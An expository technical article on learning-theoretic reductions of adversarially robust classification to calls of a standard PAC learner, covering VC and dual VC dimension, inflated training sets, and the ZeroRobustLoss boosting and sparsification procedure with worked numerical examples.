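# Reducing adversarially robust learning to calls of a standard, non-robust learner

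## The problem, the learner that may be called, and what is counted

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Faint noise can do this to a photograph, and *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) also mentions small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars. Adversarially robust learning is the task of finding, from unaltered training examples, a classifier that stays correct under every alteration the adversary may make once the classifier is in use. Attacks on the training data are a separate subject. Most learning algorithms do not guarantee this robustness and aim only for classifiers that are right on most fresh, unaltered examples. A reduction of robust learning to standard learning is a procedure that produces a robust classifier with such an algorithm as its only learning tool. The procedure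 runs the algorithm several times, on training sets that it constructs. The theory of such reductions is largely about how many runs and how many examples they need.

Four inputs are enough to show how far standard and robust performance can come apart. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and only four of them ever occur, each a quarter of the time: 1 and 2, which are negative, and 7 and 8, which are positive. The adversary may shift a number by up to 2 in either direction, so 2 may arrive as 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The available classifiers are cuts. The cut at t labels t and everything above it positive, and everything below it negative. Five cuts label all four inputs correctly:

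| Cut at | Standard error | Inputs on which an adversary can win | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 and 8 | 1/2 |

The cut at 7 makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an adversary can make it err half the time by presenting 7 or 8 as 6. A natural learning rule for cuts is to put the cut at the smallest number labeled positive in the training set. Once 7 appears in the data, this rule returns the cut at 7, and more data of the same kind will never change that.

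### Standard and robust error

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, drawn at random from an unknown distribution. The standard error of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y. The target class C, here the cuts, is the set of classifiers against which a learned classifier is compared.

An algorithm PAC (probably approximately correct) learns C if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number of examples m(ε, δ) that suffices for every distribution on which some member of C has zero error. Sufficing means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a classifier whose error is at most ε. The smallest-positive-number rule PAC learns the cuts. It errs only on numbers between the true cut and the smallest positive example. That stretch can have probability above ε only if all m examples missed a region of probability at least ε, which happens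 with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. So ln(1/δ)/ε examples suffice, which is 93 examples for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. "Standard learner", written A, will mean an algorithm with such a guarantee.

The adversary enters through the perturbation set U(x), which contains every altered version of x that the adversary may present, normally including x itself. For images a common choice, which Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, take as their example, lets each pixel value move by at most a small amount. The symbol |U| stands for the largest number of perturbations that any input has, which is 5 for the shifted numbers. The robust error of h is

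Pr over (x, y) [ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ].

One bad perturbation among a million therefore spoils the whole example. If U(x) contains only x, robust error and standard error coincide.

A distribution is robustly realizable if some classifier in C has zero robust error, as the cut at 5 does in the table. Robust PAC learning is defined like standard PAC learning, with robust error replacing standard error throughout. In the agnostic setting, C need not contain a classifier with zero robust error, and the learner must come within ε of the lowest robust error in C. For instance, if the adversary can shift numbers by 3, both 2 and 7 can become 4, although their labels differ, so no classifier, whether or not it is in C, can be robust on both. The best cut then has robust error 1/2, and an agnostic learner must achieve robust error at most 1/2 + ε.

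Empirical risk minimization, or ERM, returns a classifier in C with the fewest errors on the training set. Given the four numbers, ERM may return any of the five cuts in the table. Robust ERM returns a classifier in C with the smallest robust error on the training set, so it must return the cut at 5. Adversarial training, the usual defence in practice, is a heuristic for robust ERM. When some classifier in C has zero robust error on the training set, the goal of robust ERM is equivalent to finding a classifier in C with no errors on the inflated training set, which contains the training examples and all their perturbations, each with the label of its original. The four numbers inflate to twenty labelled entries, with some repeats, and a classifier has zero robust error on the four exactly when it has zero standard error on the twenty.

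ERM and robust ERM are both proper learners, meaning that they always return a member of C. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote of several members. A majority vote of three cuts is just the middle cut, but a majority vote of three intervals may not be an interval. For example, the numbers that lie in at least two of the intervals 0 to 2, 4 to 6 and 0 to 6 are those from 0 to 2 and from 4 to 6, which no single interval can match.

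Any class that can be learned in the standard sense can be learned by a proper learner, which outputs only classifiers from the class, but robust learning sometimes requires a classifier from outside it. Montasser's thesis builds a counterexample from m inputs, all positive, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each subset of these inputs, it defines one classifier that is wrong at a single point in the perturbation set of each input in the subset and right everywhere else. No two classifiers are wrong at the same point. This class is about as simple as possible in how it labels points, but every subset of the inputs is the set on which some classifier fails to be robust, so robustness on the training inputs reveals little about robustness on the rest. The thesis uses classifiers of this kind to construct, for every sample size m, a class on which any proper learner given m examples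 has, for some robustly realizable distribution, robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. It then combines these classes into one that no proper learner can robustly learn from any number of examples. In the basic construction, a majority vote of any three classifiers is right everywhere, because at most one classifier is wrong at any given point.

### VC dimension and its dual

Nearly every bound on this subject uses two numbers that measure how rich a class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension d (for Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Cuts have d = 1 because they shatter any single number but no pair, since no cut makes the smaller number positive and the larger one negative. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and ERM then learns it.

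The dual VC dimension d* exchanges the roles of inputs and classifiers. Inputs shatter a set of k classifiers if each of the 2^k possible patterns of answers occurs at some input, and d* is the size of the largest shattered set of classifiers in the class. No number is positive for the cut at 6 and negative for the cut at 3, so these two cuts are not shattered. The same holds for any two cuts, so d* = 1 as well.

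Halfspaces are a clearer example. A halfspace classifier in the plane has a straight line as its boundary and labels one side positive. Two crossing lines cut the plane into four regions, one for each pattern of answers, so points shatter two halfspaces. Three lines make at most seven regions, but shattering three classifiers requires eight patterns, so d* = 2. The same count works in n-dimensional space. *Decomposing arrangements of hyperplanes* (2017) gives the maximum number of regions that k hyperplanes can make as the sum of the binomial coefficients "k choose i" for i from 0 to n. For k = n + 1 this is 2^(n+1) − 1, one fewer than shattering requires. So d* = n, which *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2025) also proves. The ordinary VC dimension of halfspaces is n + 1, according to *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets* (2017). Papers on robust learning often treat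 the two dimensions as equal for halfspaces, as *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) does. They are equal when every boundary passes through the origin and differ by one otherwise.

In general, d* can be exponentially larger than d, but it is always less than 2^(d+1). If inputs shattered 2^(d+1) classifiers, we could number the classifiers in binary with d + 1 digits and, for each digit, pick an input that is positive for exactly the classifiers with a 1 there. The class would then shatter these d + 1 inputs, which contradicts the definition of d. The largest remaining value, 2^(d+1) − 1, is attainable. For example, with three classifiers and eight inputs, one for each pattern of answers, d* = 3 and d = 1, because labelling two inputs in all four ways would take four classifiers. For many natural classes, including some neural networks, the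 two dimensions are equal or polynomially related. Still, a bound that contains d* can be exponential in d, and bounds for reductions often contain d*.

### What a reduction may do

Many good standard learning algorithms exist, and many systems already run one with no robustness guarantee. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, therefore looked for a wrapper, a generic procedure that takes any standard learner and a description of the adversary and learns robustly without changing the learner's internals.

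In their formal definition, a reduction for a given U receives a training set S and a black-box learner A. It makes T calls to A, each on a data set of m0 examples that it has constructed, and each call returns a classifier. The calls may be adaptive, meaning that the data set for one call can depend on the classifiers returned by earlier calls. The reduction's final output can be any classifier, inside C or outside it. In the basic version of the problem, the reduction has the full list of perturbations of every training example. It has no information about C except what it can learn by calling A.

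Two calls are enough for the example with four numbers. The first call, on the original examples, returns the cut at 7. The reduction checks this cut against the lists of perturbations and finds that it labels 5 and 6 negative, although both are perturbations of the positive input 7. It adds 5 and 6 to the data with positive labels and calls the learner again. The smallest positive number is now 5, so the second call returns the cut at 5, which is robust.

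This works because the learner's guarantee covers the constructed data. A PAC learner has to succeed on every distribution that some member of C labels perfectly, and if the data are robustly realizable, the robust classifier labels the perturbations perfectly too. An example in Montasser's thesis shows why the guarantee has to cover the perturbations. For each n there is a positive input, a negative input and a point z that is a perturbation of both. The class contains every classifier that labels the positive and negative inputs correctly, however it labels the points z. Under a robustly realizable distribution, the points z occur only as perturbations, never as examples. An algorithm that ignores the data and picks a classifier from the class by flipping a coin for each z therefore has standard error 0 on every such distribution, but its expected robust error is 1/2. No algorithm can robustly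 learn this class to any error below 1/2. This does not contradict the existence of reductions, because the class has infinite VC dimension. No algorithm can PAC learn it once distributions over the points z are allowed, and a reduction would have to use those distributions.

This problem also differs from repairing one fixed classifier because it allows access to a learning algorithm. Salman, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier without changing the classifier itself. Their method therefore works even on commercial vision services whose models outsiders cannot retrain. For an input x, it outputs a label and a radius, in Euclidean distance, within which no change to x alters that label. As Montasser and colleagues point out, this does not guarantee that the label is correct or that the radius is as large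 as one would like, so a small standard error of the original classifier implies no bound on the robust error of the repaired one. In the example with four numbers, somebody who has only the cut at 7 can work out that its answer on 7 is fragile, but not whether the boundary belongs at 5 or at 9. A reduction can use training examples and further calls to the learner to move the boundary, so it needs the data and the right to retrain.

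The PAC guarantee limits how much error A makes on the distribution in use, but not where the errors fall or how irregular the returned classifier may be. Montasser and colleagues therefore also assume that im(A), the set of all classifiers that A might return on any training set, has finite VC dimension. The reductions in question end in a vote among many returned classifiers. For the number of training examples to stay independent of |U|, a small random sample of the voters must be able to represent all of them at every input, and the required sample size is proportional to the dual VC dimension of im(A). Success on the training examples must also carry over to fresh ones, and the argument for that uses the ordinary VC dimension of im(A). For a proper learner the assumption holds automatically, since im(A) lies inside C. An improper learner can satisfy the assumption and still have a bound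 that depends on |U|. The same paper mentions a "crazy" one whose im(A) has VC dimension proportional to |U| although the target class has VC dimension at most 1. In bounds for reductions that call A, d and d* therefore refer to im(A). For a proper learner they are no larger than the dimensions of C.

### Four costs

Training examples are the first thing to count, since each comes from the real distribution and somebody usually has to label it. Perturbations inherit the labels of their examples, so they need no new ones. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice for robust learning in the robustly realizable case, whatever the perturbation sets are. This is the same order as for standard learning, at least in the worst case over distributions. Their learner, however, calls robust ERM, a much stronger tool than A. Someone who has only A must first build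 a substitute for robust ERM out of standard calls, and Montasser observes that the known reductions do this.

The number of calls, T, is counted separately. Each call is a complete training run, and in practice the limit may be on the number of training runs. Extra examples do not always make up for too few calls. For learners that call robust ERM, Montasser proves that there are classes on which fewer than d* calls leave a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many training examples the learner has.

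Call size, m0, is the number of examples given to A in one call. It differs from the size of the training set because a constructed data set may repeat examples and include perturbations. A small call gives only a modest guarantee, such as an error of at most 1/3 on the constructed distribution, so the reduction must combine many of the resulting classifiers. A larger call can give a stronger guarantee on its own. Two reductions with the same number of calls, T, can therefore pass very different amounts of data through the learner.

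Finally, there are queries about perturbations, which a reduction may need to find out what the adversary can do to a training example. The simplest assumption is that the reduction has a list of the possible perturbations. It may instead have a mistake oracle, an attack procedure that takes a classifier and an example and returns a perturbation that fools the classifier, or reports that there is none. Given the cut at 7 and the positive input 8, it would return 6. A third option is a sampling oracle, which draws perturbations at random according to weights that the reduction supplies. The form of access matters because perturbation sets are often huge. If each pixel in a greyscale image of 784 pixels can go up one step, go down one step or stay as it is, the image has 3^784 perturbations. That number has 375 digits, but its base-2 logarithm is only about 1,243. A reduction whose number of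 calls grows with log |U| could conceivably make that many calls for such an image, but it could never write out the list.

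## Calling the learner once on every perturbed training example

The simplest reduction builds the whole inflated training set first, then calls the learner once. For the four numbers with shifts of up to 2, the inflated set has twenty entries, twelve of them distinct. The numbers from −1 to 4 are labeled negative, and the numbers from 5 to 10 are labeled positive. The smallest number labeled positive is 5, so the learning rule for cuts returns the robust cut at 5 on the first call. It needed two calls when it started from the original examples.

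### A learner that fits its data exactly

With m training examples and k = |U|, the inflated set has at most mk entries. If the data are robustly realizable, some classifier in C labels all of these entries correctly. One call to a standard ERM on the inflated set therefore returns a classifier that is correct on every perturbation of every training example, as robust ERM requires.

If realizability fails, so that no classifier in C is perfect, the ERM still minimises the number of misclassified entries, but this may not minimise the number of examples that have a misclassified entry. The procedure's drawback is the size of the call. With 50,000 training images and 1,000 perturbations of each, the learner receives 50 million images at once.

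### A learner that is only approximately right

Montasser and colleagues' 2020 paper on reductions describes ERM as a very specific type of learner. The PAC guarantee ensures only that the error is small, and a small error on an inflated set can still mean a high robust error. Take 1,000 examples with 1,000 perturbations each. A classifier that labels 99.9% of the million entries correctly gets 1,000 entries wrong. If those errors are spread evenly, the classifier mislabels one perturbation of every example, so its robust error on the training set is 1.

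In general, suppose every example has k perturbations and a classifier has error η on the inflated set. It gets ηmk entries wrong, and each of them can spoil a different example, so all we can conclude is that

robust error on the training set ≤ kη.

This bound is useless at η = 1/k. To be sure that no training example is open to attack, we need η below 1/(mk), so that the number of wrong entries is less than one and therefore zero.

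A general learner A also cannot take the inflated set as its input, as an ERM can, because the PAC guarantee holds for examples drawn at random from a distribution. The reduction therefore draws entries from the inflated set at random, with replacement, and passes them to A. Even the best standard learners need on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/η examples in the worst case, or (d + log(1/δ))mk at the accuracy we need, so the sample is larger than the inflated set itself. For cuts, this is because the rule is right on the whole inflated set exactly when the smallest positive entry is among the draws. After a million draws from a million distinct entries, any particular entry is still missing with probability about 37%, and it takes about 4.6 million draws to reduce that to 1%.

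A variant that looks like less work avoids the list. It replaces each training example with one of its perturbations, chosen uniformly at random, keeps the label, and calls A once. If a classifier has robust error r, then with probability r a random example has a perturbation that the classifier mislabels, and the random choice picks such a perturbation with probability at least 1/k. The classifier's standard error on randomly perturbed data is therefore at least r/k, so a standard error of at most ε/k on such data guarantees a robust error of at most ε. This guarantee covers fresh examples too, because every draw starts from a new example. But each draw now needs its own label. For cuts, a standard error of 5% with 99% confidence took 93 examples. A robust error of 5% against 1,000 perturbations takes, by this argument, about 92,100.

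A reduction can make do with somewhat less accuracy per call if it makes more calls. Montasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes and learners, a reduction needs at least log |U| / log(2/ε) calls if each call returns a classifier with error up to ε on the data constructed for it. The result assumes a training set of at most |U|^9/8 examples, which is hardly a restriction. The table gives this bound for |U| = 2^20, about a million perturbations. For scale, the last column shows how many examples are enough for the rule for cuts to reach the same error with 99% confidence.

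| Error allowed in each call | Calls needed, at least | Call size for cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 14 |
| 1/100 | 3 | 461 |
| 1/1,000 | 2 | 4,606 |
| 2/2^20 | 1 | about 2.4 million |

The lower bound on the number of calls drops to one only when ε is as small as 2/|U|, so a single call does require an error of order 1/k. A larger call helps only by lowering the error, since the bound holds even if each call gives the learner an entire distribution. Going from one call to two cuts the call size in the table by a factor of more than 500, so using a single call is inefficient when k is large. With an error of 1/3, boosting can make every training example robust to attack using a number of calls proportional to log(mk).

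### From the training set to new examples

Suppose the single call returns a classifier with zero robust error on the training set. Whether it is also robust on new examples depends on how many different patterns of robust errors the classifiers in C can produce. The robust-loss class describes these patterns with one function for each classifier h in C. The function gives an example the value 1 if h misclassifies some perturbation of it, and 0 otherwise. If this class has finite VC dimension D, robust ERM succeeds with a number of examples proportional to D, by the same theory that covers standard ERM.

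For finite perturbation sets a short count, which *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) sets out, bounds D. Suppose the robust-loss class shatters n examples, so that all 2^n patterns of failure occur. The n examples have at most kn perturbations between them, and the labels that a classifier gives to those perturbations determine on which examples it fails. A standard result, Sauer's lemma, limits the number of ways in which a class of VC dimension d can label kn points to (ekn/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. Hence

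2^n ≤ (ekn/d)^d, or, with r = n/d, r ≤ log₂(ek) + log₂ r.

Since log₂ r is small compared with r, r is of order log k and D is O(d log k). *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives the bound in this form.

The bound on D grows slowly with the number of perturbations per example. For d = 10, the inequality gives D ≤ 153 with a thousand perturbations, D ≤ 260 with a million, and a bound of about 12,500 for the greyscale images, which have 3^784 perturbations each.

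So about d log(k)/ε training examples suffice for robust error ε, up to further logarithmic factors. Montasser credits this bound, which uses a single call to robust ERM, to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*. That paper's abstract gives a weaker bound, which grows slightly faster than dk/ε². Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, had already obtained a nearly logarithmic dependence on k with a majority vote, but wrote that they did not know whether robust ERM or any other proper learner could match it.

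With an exact ERM, the single call on the inflated set thus needs about d log(k)/ε labelled examples, and the learner receives k times that many examples. Using one random perturbation per example needs about dk/ε labelled examples, and the learner receives the same number. Inflation needs far fewer labels but does not reduce the amount of data the learner processes.

### Perturbation sets without a size limit

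If U(x) is infinite, as it is when an adversary may move a point anywhere within a ball, then kn is infinite and the count gives no bound on D. Robust ERM can still work in this case. As *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out, when every perturbation set is the whole input space, D is only 1. An adversary that strong can make any classifier that uses both labels err on every example, so the only other patterns of failure are those of the two constant classifiers.

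Other unlimited sets defeat every proper learner, even for classes of VC dimension 1. The proof by Montasser and colleagues starts from the class described earlier, whose classifiers are each wrong at one private point near every input in some chosen subset. It takes 3m positive inputs and keeps only the classifiers that fail on exactly m of them. The unknown distribution is uniform on 2m of the inputs, so some classifier in the class fails only on the other m and is perfectly robust. The learner sees m examples and can easily avoid failing on them, but any classifier it returns from the class must fail on m of the 3m inputs. If the m examples are all different, 2m inputs remain unseen. Half of these belong to the distribution, and the learner cannot tell from the data which half. On average, at least m/2 of the failures are therefore among the distribution's 2m inputs, and the expected robust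 error is at least 1/4. Since the error cannot exceed 1, it must be above 1/8 with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8)/(7/8) = 1/7. Repeated examples only leave more inputs unseen. To cover all sample sizes at once, the proof takes one such block of inputs for every m and makes each block's classifiers mislabel the inputs of all the other blocks, so that returning a classifier from another block does not help.

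In this example, robust ERM always has zero robust error on the training set, and every classifier in the block labels all the unaltered inputs correctly. The errors occur only on perturbations of unseen examples, and a standard call on the inflated set cannot prevent them.

The construction also explains why the bound for finite sets contains log k. Each input needs a private point for every classifier that fails on it. With m = 10 there are 30 inputs, and the number of classifiers that fail on a given input is 29 choose 9, or 10,015,005. About ten million perturbations per input are therefore enough to defeat every proper learner that has ten examples. Each additional example multiplies the required number of perturbations by roughly seven, so the number of examples a proper learner needs can grow in proportion to log k. Montasser and colleagues note that this holds for any VC dimension.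 Only a learner that can output a classifier outside the class, such as a majority vote, can avoid the log k factor.

All of this depends on counting an example as an error when even one perturbation is misclassified. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a similar class under a softer criterion that ignores a small share of the perturbations. The robust-loss class has VC dimension above m when no perturbations are ignored, but the dimension falls to 1 once the ignored share is large enough to cover the private points.

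### Telling the failures apart

Measuring the returned classifier's robust error on the training set and on held-out labelled examples distinguishes most cases. Neither measurement requires another training run.

If the robust error on the training set is above zero, the call has failed as a substitute for robust ERM. The robust error is the share of examples with at least one wrong entry in the inflated set. The share of correct entries can be 99.9% while every example is open to attack, so it is not a useful measure here. If the learner is an exact ERM, any remaining error proves that no classifier in C is robust on the whole training set. With any other standard learner, the more likely explanation is that the learner is not accurate enough, and the remedy is a larger call or more calls. Collecting more labelled examples does not help, because it enlarges the inflated set and so lowers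 the threshold 1/(mk) that the learner's error must stay below.

The check is only as reliable as the search it uses. Suppose one perturbation in a million fools the classifier. A search that tries a thousand at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding such a perturbation, so finding none is almost no evidence that the classifier is robust. Checking a full list of perturbations or using a true mistake oracle would show whether any of them fools the classifier.

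A classifier that passes on the training set but fails on held-out examples has a different problem. A small held-out set is enough to detect it. If the robust error is above 1/8, the chance that 35 held-out examples all pass is below 1%. Montasser points to the same pattern in practice, where adversarial training often produces models with low robust error on the training data and high robust error on new data. Proper learning may not be the cause. Too few training examples can produce the same pattern, and in 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether the gap between proper and improper learners exists for any neural network class of interest.

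For finite k, if m is well above d log(k)/ε and the data are robustly realizable, a classifier from C with zero robust error on the training set should also be robust on new examples. A large gap between training and test robust error therefore means that one of these assumptions is false. For unlimited perturbation sets, watching whether the gap closes as data accumulate is less informative than it seems. In the 2019 construction, the gap closes on each distribution once the sample has covered all 2m inputs, but no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution. It is more useful to train several classifiers on different random samples and compare the perturbations that fool them. In the construction, no perturbation fools two different classifiers from the same block, so a majority vote can help. If one perturbation fools most of the classifiers, the vote will be wrong there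 too.

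## Boosting a standard learner until no training example can be attacked

A majority vote protects an example only if no perturbation makes half or more of the voters misclassify it, and separate runs of a learner may all fail on the same perturbations. Boosting prevents this by shifting weight after each call towards the perturbations that the latest classifier mislabeled, so a learner that keeps its weighted error low cannot keep making the same mistakes. The 2020 algorithm of Montasser and colleagues boosts on the inflated training set in a procedure named ZeroRobustLoss. On robustly realizable data, the procedure returns a vote with zero robust error on the training set, although each call to A only has to reach an error of 1/3.

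### The procedure

Given a training set of m examples, ZeroRobustLoss works as follows.

1. Inflate the set: list every perturbation of every example, with the label of its original. Let N be the number of entries, which is at most m|U|.
2. Give every entry the weight 1/N.
3. Draw m0 entries at random according to the weights, with replacement, and call A on them.
4. Add up the weights of all the entries in the inflated set that the returned classifier mislabels. If this weighted error is above 1/3, discard the classifier and go back to step 3 with the same weights.
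5. Multiply the weight of each correctly labeled entry by a fixed factor β below 1, leave the other weights alone, and rescale so that they all add up to 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are T accepted classifiers.
7. Pick a small number of the T classifiers at random and take their majority vote. If the vote mislabels any entry, pick again. Otherwise return it.

Steps 2 to 6 make up the α-Boost algorithm. If D_t(z) is the weight of an entry with input z and label y in round t, and h_t is the classifier accepted in that round, the update is

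D_{t+1}(z) = D_t(z)/Z_t × (e^(−2α) if h_t(z) = y, and 1 otherwise),

where Z_t is the rescaling constant, so β = e^(−2α). The settings are

T = ⌈112 ln N⌉ and α = ½ ln(1 + √(2 ln N / T)).

With this T, the square root is about 0.134 for every N, so β is about 0.88. A correctly labeled entry loses about 12% of its weight relative to a mislabeled one.

In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) describe the same method and prove that it works. Unlike their better-known algorithm, AdaBoost, α-Boost requires knowing in advance how accurate the classifiers will be, but its step size is fixed and all its voters count equally.

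On robustly realizable data, the PAC guarantee covers the inflated set under any weights, so step 4 eventually accepts a classifier. With ε = δ = 1/3, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 2/3, so a round takes at most 1.5 calls on average. Each call needs only enough examples for that guarantee to hold, and four are enough for cuts. Montasser and colleagues write a larger m0, of order d d* log d*, because they use the same symbol for the outer loop later added around this procedure.

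### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the training set is one positive example with three perturbations, a, b and c, and every classifier that A returns at this level of accuracy mislabels exactly one of the three. Each such classifier has robust error 1 on the training set, because it mislabels a perturbation of the only example. Here N = 3, T = 124 and β = 0.8825.

| Round | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c | Mislabeled | Weighted error |
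|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | a | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.362 | 0.319 | 0.319 | b | 0.319 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.306 | c | 0.306 |

In round 2, the procedure would reject a classifier that mislabels a again, because its weighted error would be 0.362. In round 3, it rejects mistakes on a and b, so the classifier can only be wrong on c. After that, two classifiers have been right on each point and one has been wrong, so the weights are equal again and the cycle restarts. The majority vote of these three classifiers already has zero robust error. After all 124 rounds, each point has at least 82 classifiers (66%) that are right on it.

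A more accurate learner can repeat the same mistake for more rounds before the procedure rejects it. In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 7 and 8, the inflated set has twelve distinct entries. If A kept returning the cut at 6, its only mistake would be on the entry 5, which starts with a weight of 1/12. After 14 rounds, the weight of 5 would be above 1/3. The procedure would then reject every cut that mislabels 5 until cuts that label it correctly had lowered its weight.

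### Why 112 ln N rounds are enough

The proof compares the weight of one entry with the total weight. Leave out the rescaling, so that every entry starts with weight 1 and the total is N. Each accepted classifier is right on at least 2/3 of the current weight, and the update multiplies that part by β. The total therefore shrinks in every round to at most 1 − (2/3)(1 − β) = (1 + 2β)/3 of its previous value. An entry that c of the T classifiers label correctly ends with weight β^c. Since a single entry cannot weigh more than the total,

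β^c ≤ N ((1 + 2β)/3)^T.

Taking logarithms and dividing by T gives a lower bound on the share of voters that are right at this entry:

c/T ≥ [ ln(3/(1 + 2β)) − (ln N)/T ] / ln(1/β).

With β = 0.882 and (ln N)/T = 1/112, the right-hand side is (0.0818 − 0.0089)/0.1254, or about 58%. This is slightly more than the 5/9 (55.6%) that Montasser and colleagues use. The simplified bound in the main text of Freund and Schapire's paper gives only 52%, which is still a majority but leaves less room for the thinning in step 7.

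The bound holds for every entry, and the entries include every perturbation of every training example. The majority vote of the T classifiers therefore labels all these perturbations correctly, so its robust error on the training set is zero. A single call to the standard learner could guarantee this only with an error below 1/N.

For 1,000 examples with a million perturbations each, the inflated set has N = 1 billion points and ln N is 20.72, so boosting takes T = 2,322 rounds. Allowing for rejected classifiers, the expected number of calls is at most about 3,500. For cuts, each call uses four examples, so the learner processes about 14,000 examples in total. A single call on random draws from the same inflated set would need about 4.6 billion draws to classify every point in the set correctly with 99% confidence. Ten times as many perturbations per example would add 257 rounds.

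Most of the computation now happens outside the learner. Step 4 evaluates each returned classifier on a billion entries, for a total of more than two trillion evaluations over 2,322 rounds. A sampling oracle can replace the list in some cases, but the plain procedure needs the list. The rounds must also run one after another, since the weights in each round depend on the classifiers from earlier rounds. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2024 result that boosters with black-box access to the learner can need exponentially more calls to it if they use substantially fewer sequential rounds.

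The procedure also needs N to be finite. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues used α-Boost with infinite perturbation sets, but they ran robust ERM on small subsets of the original examples. A finite training set has finitely many subsets, so only finitely many classifiers could result. Perturbations on which all these classifiers agree are interchangeable, so they needed only one for each pattern of predictions. A standard learner has to be trained on the perturbations themselves. If there are infinitely many of them, it may return infinitely many different classifiers, so the perturbations can't be reduced to a finite set in this way.

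### Thinning the vote

A vote among 2,322 classifiers does no harm on the training set, but the number of classifiers grows with log |U|, and larger votes can form more complicated classifiers, which take more training examples to learn reliably. Step 7, called sparsification, removes this dependence on |U|. The technique comes from *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015), which used it to show that a small part of a labeled sample can be enough to recover all its labels.

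Sparsification keeps a random sample of the voters. At any single entry, at least 5/9 of the voters are right, so a large enough sample will very probably have a correct majority as well. But the sample needs a correct majority at all N entries at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the share of correct voters drops from 5/9 to 1/2 or less in a sample of n voters is at most e^(−n/162) at any one entry. Adding up these probabilities over a billion entries gives a useful bound only if n is above 162 ln N, or about 3,360, which is more voters than boosting produced.

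A better bound comes from exchanging the roles of inputs and classifiers. Each input z defines a function on classifiers, which takes h to the label h(z). These functions form the dual class, whose VC dimension is d*. The usual uniform convergence theorem says that a random sample of order (d* + log(1/δ))/ε² voters estimates the average of every function in the class to within ε, all at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. In other words, the sample reproduces the share of positive votes at every possible input, however many inputs there are. With ε = 1/18, the share of correct voters at each entry stays above

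5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2.

With δ = 1/3, a number of voters proportional to d* is enough, and each random choice succeeds with probability at least 2/3. The procedure tests the thinned vote and picks again if it fails, so the vote it returns always has zero robust error on the training set. Picking again requires no calls to A.

For cuts, 291 voters are enough for any N. The share of cuts that label z positive is the share located at or below z, so this number follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far a sample is likely to deviate from the distribution on the line it was drawn from.

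For richer classes, thinning may not shrink the vote much when |U| is small. At 1/ε² = 324 voters per unit of d*, a class with d* = 8 would need more than the 2,322 voters available. Thinning helps more as |U| grows. For 1,000 of the greyscale images with 3^784 perturbations each, α-Boost would need 97,241 rounds, but with d* = 10 the thinned vote would have only about 3,240 members.

*Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019) presents SparsiBoost, another way to thin a vote. It removes voters from a boosted classifier while changing the margin at each training point only slightly. It needs no assumption on d*, but the number of voters it keeps grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Here the points are perturbations, so the number of voters would still grow with log |U|.

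The target of 5/9 is a compromise. Moran and Yehudayoff use von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that some weighting of the classifiers gives every point a correct share of at least 2/3. The example with a, b and c shows that no higher share is possible in general, since every classifier there is wrong at one of the three points. A target closer to 2/3 takes more rounds but leaves more room for sampling error, so fewer voters are needed. The inequality from the proof gives the number of rounds for a billion entries when β suits the target:

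| Guaranteed share of correct voters | β | Rounds | 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| just over 1/2 | 1/2 | 352 | no room for thinning |
| 5/9 | 5/8 | 780 | 324 |
| 5/8 | 5/6 | 5,408 | 64 |

With β = 5/8, reaching the same 5/9 takes about a third of the 2,322 rounds. The constant 112 is therefore convenient but not necessary, and a larger step is better when each training run takes a lot of compute.

### The dimensions of the resulting votes

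The thinned votes belong to the class of majority votes of k classifiers from im(A), where k is of order d*. The VC dimension and dual VC dimension of this class determine how many examples the outer loop needs.

The VC dimension of the votes can be bounded by counting how many ways they can label n inputs. By Sauer's lemma, the classifiers in im(A) can label the inputs in at most (en/d)^d ways. A vote combines k of these classifiers, so votes can label the inputs in at most (en/d)^(dk) ways. Shattering the inputs requires 2^n labelings, which limits n to order d k log k. With k of order d*, the VC dimension is O(d d* log d*). Montasser and colleagues take this bound from a 1989 paper by Blumer and colleagues.

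For the dual dimension, take n votes, which have at most nk members between them. Each input produces a pattern of answers from these members, and that pattern determines the outcome of all n votes. Sauer's lemma, applied to the dual class, allows at most (enk/d*)^(d*) patterns. If inputs shatter the n votes, then

2^n ≤ (enk/d*)^(d*).

This is the inequality that bounded the robust-loss class earlier, with d* in place of d and the number of voters in place of the number of perturbations. Solving it the same way gives n = O(d* log k), which is O(d* log d*) for the thinned votes. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) reuses this bound.

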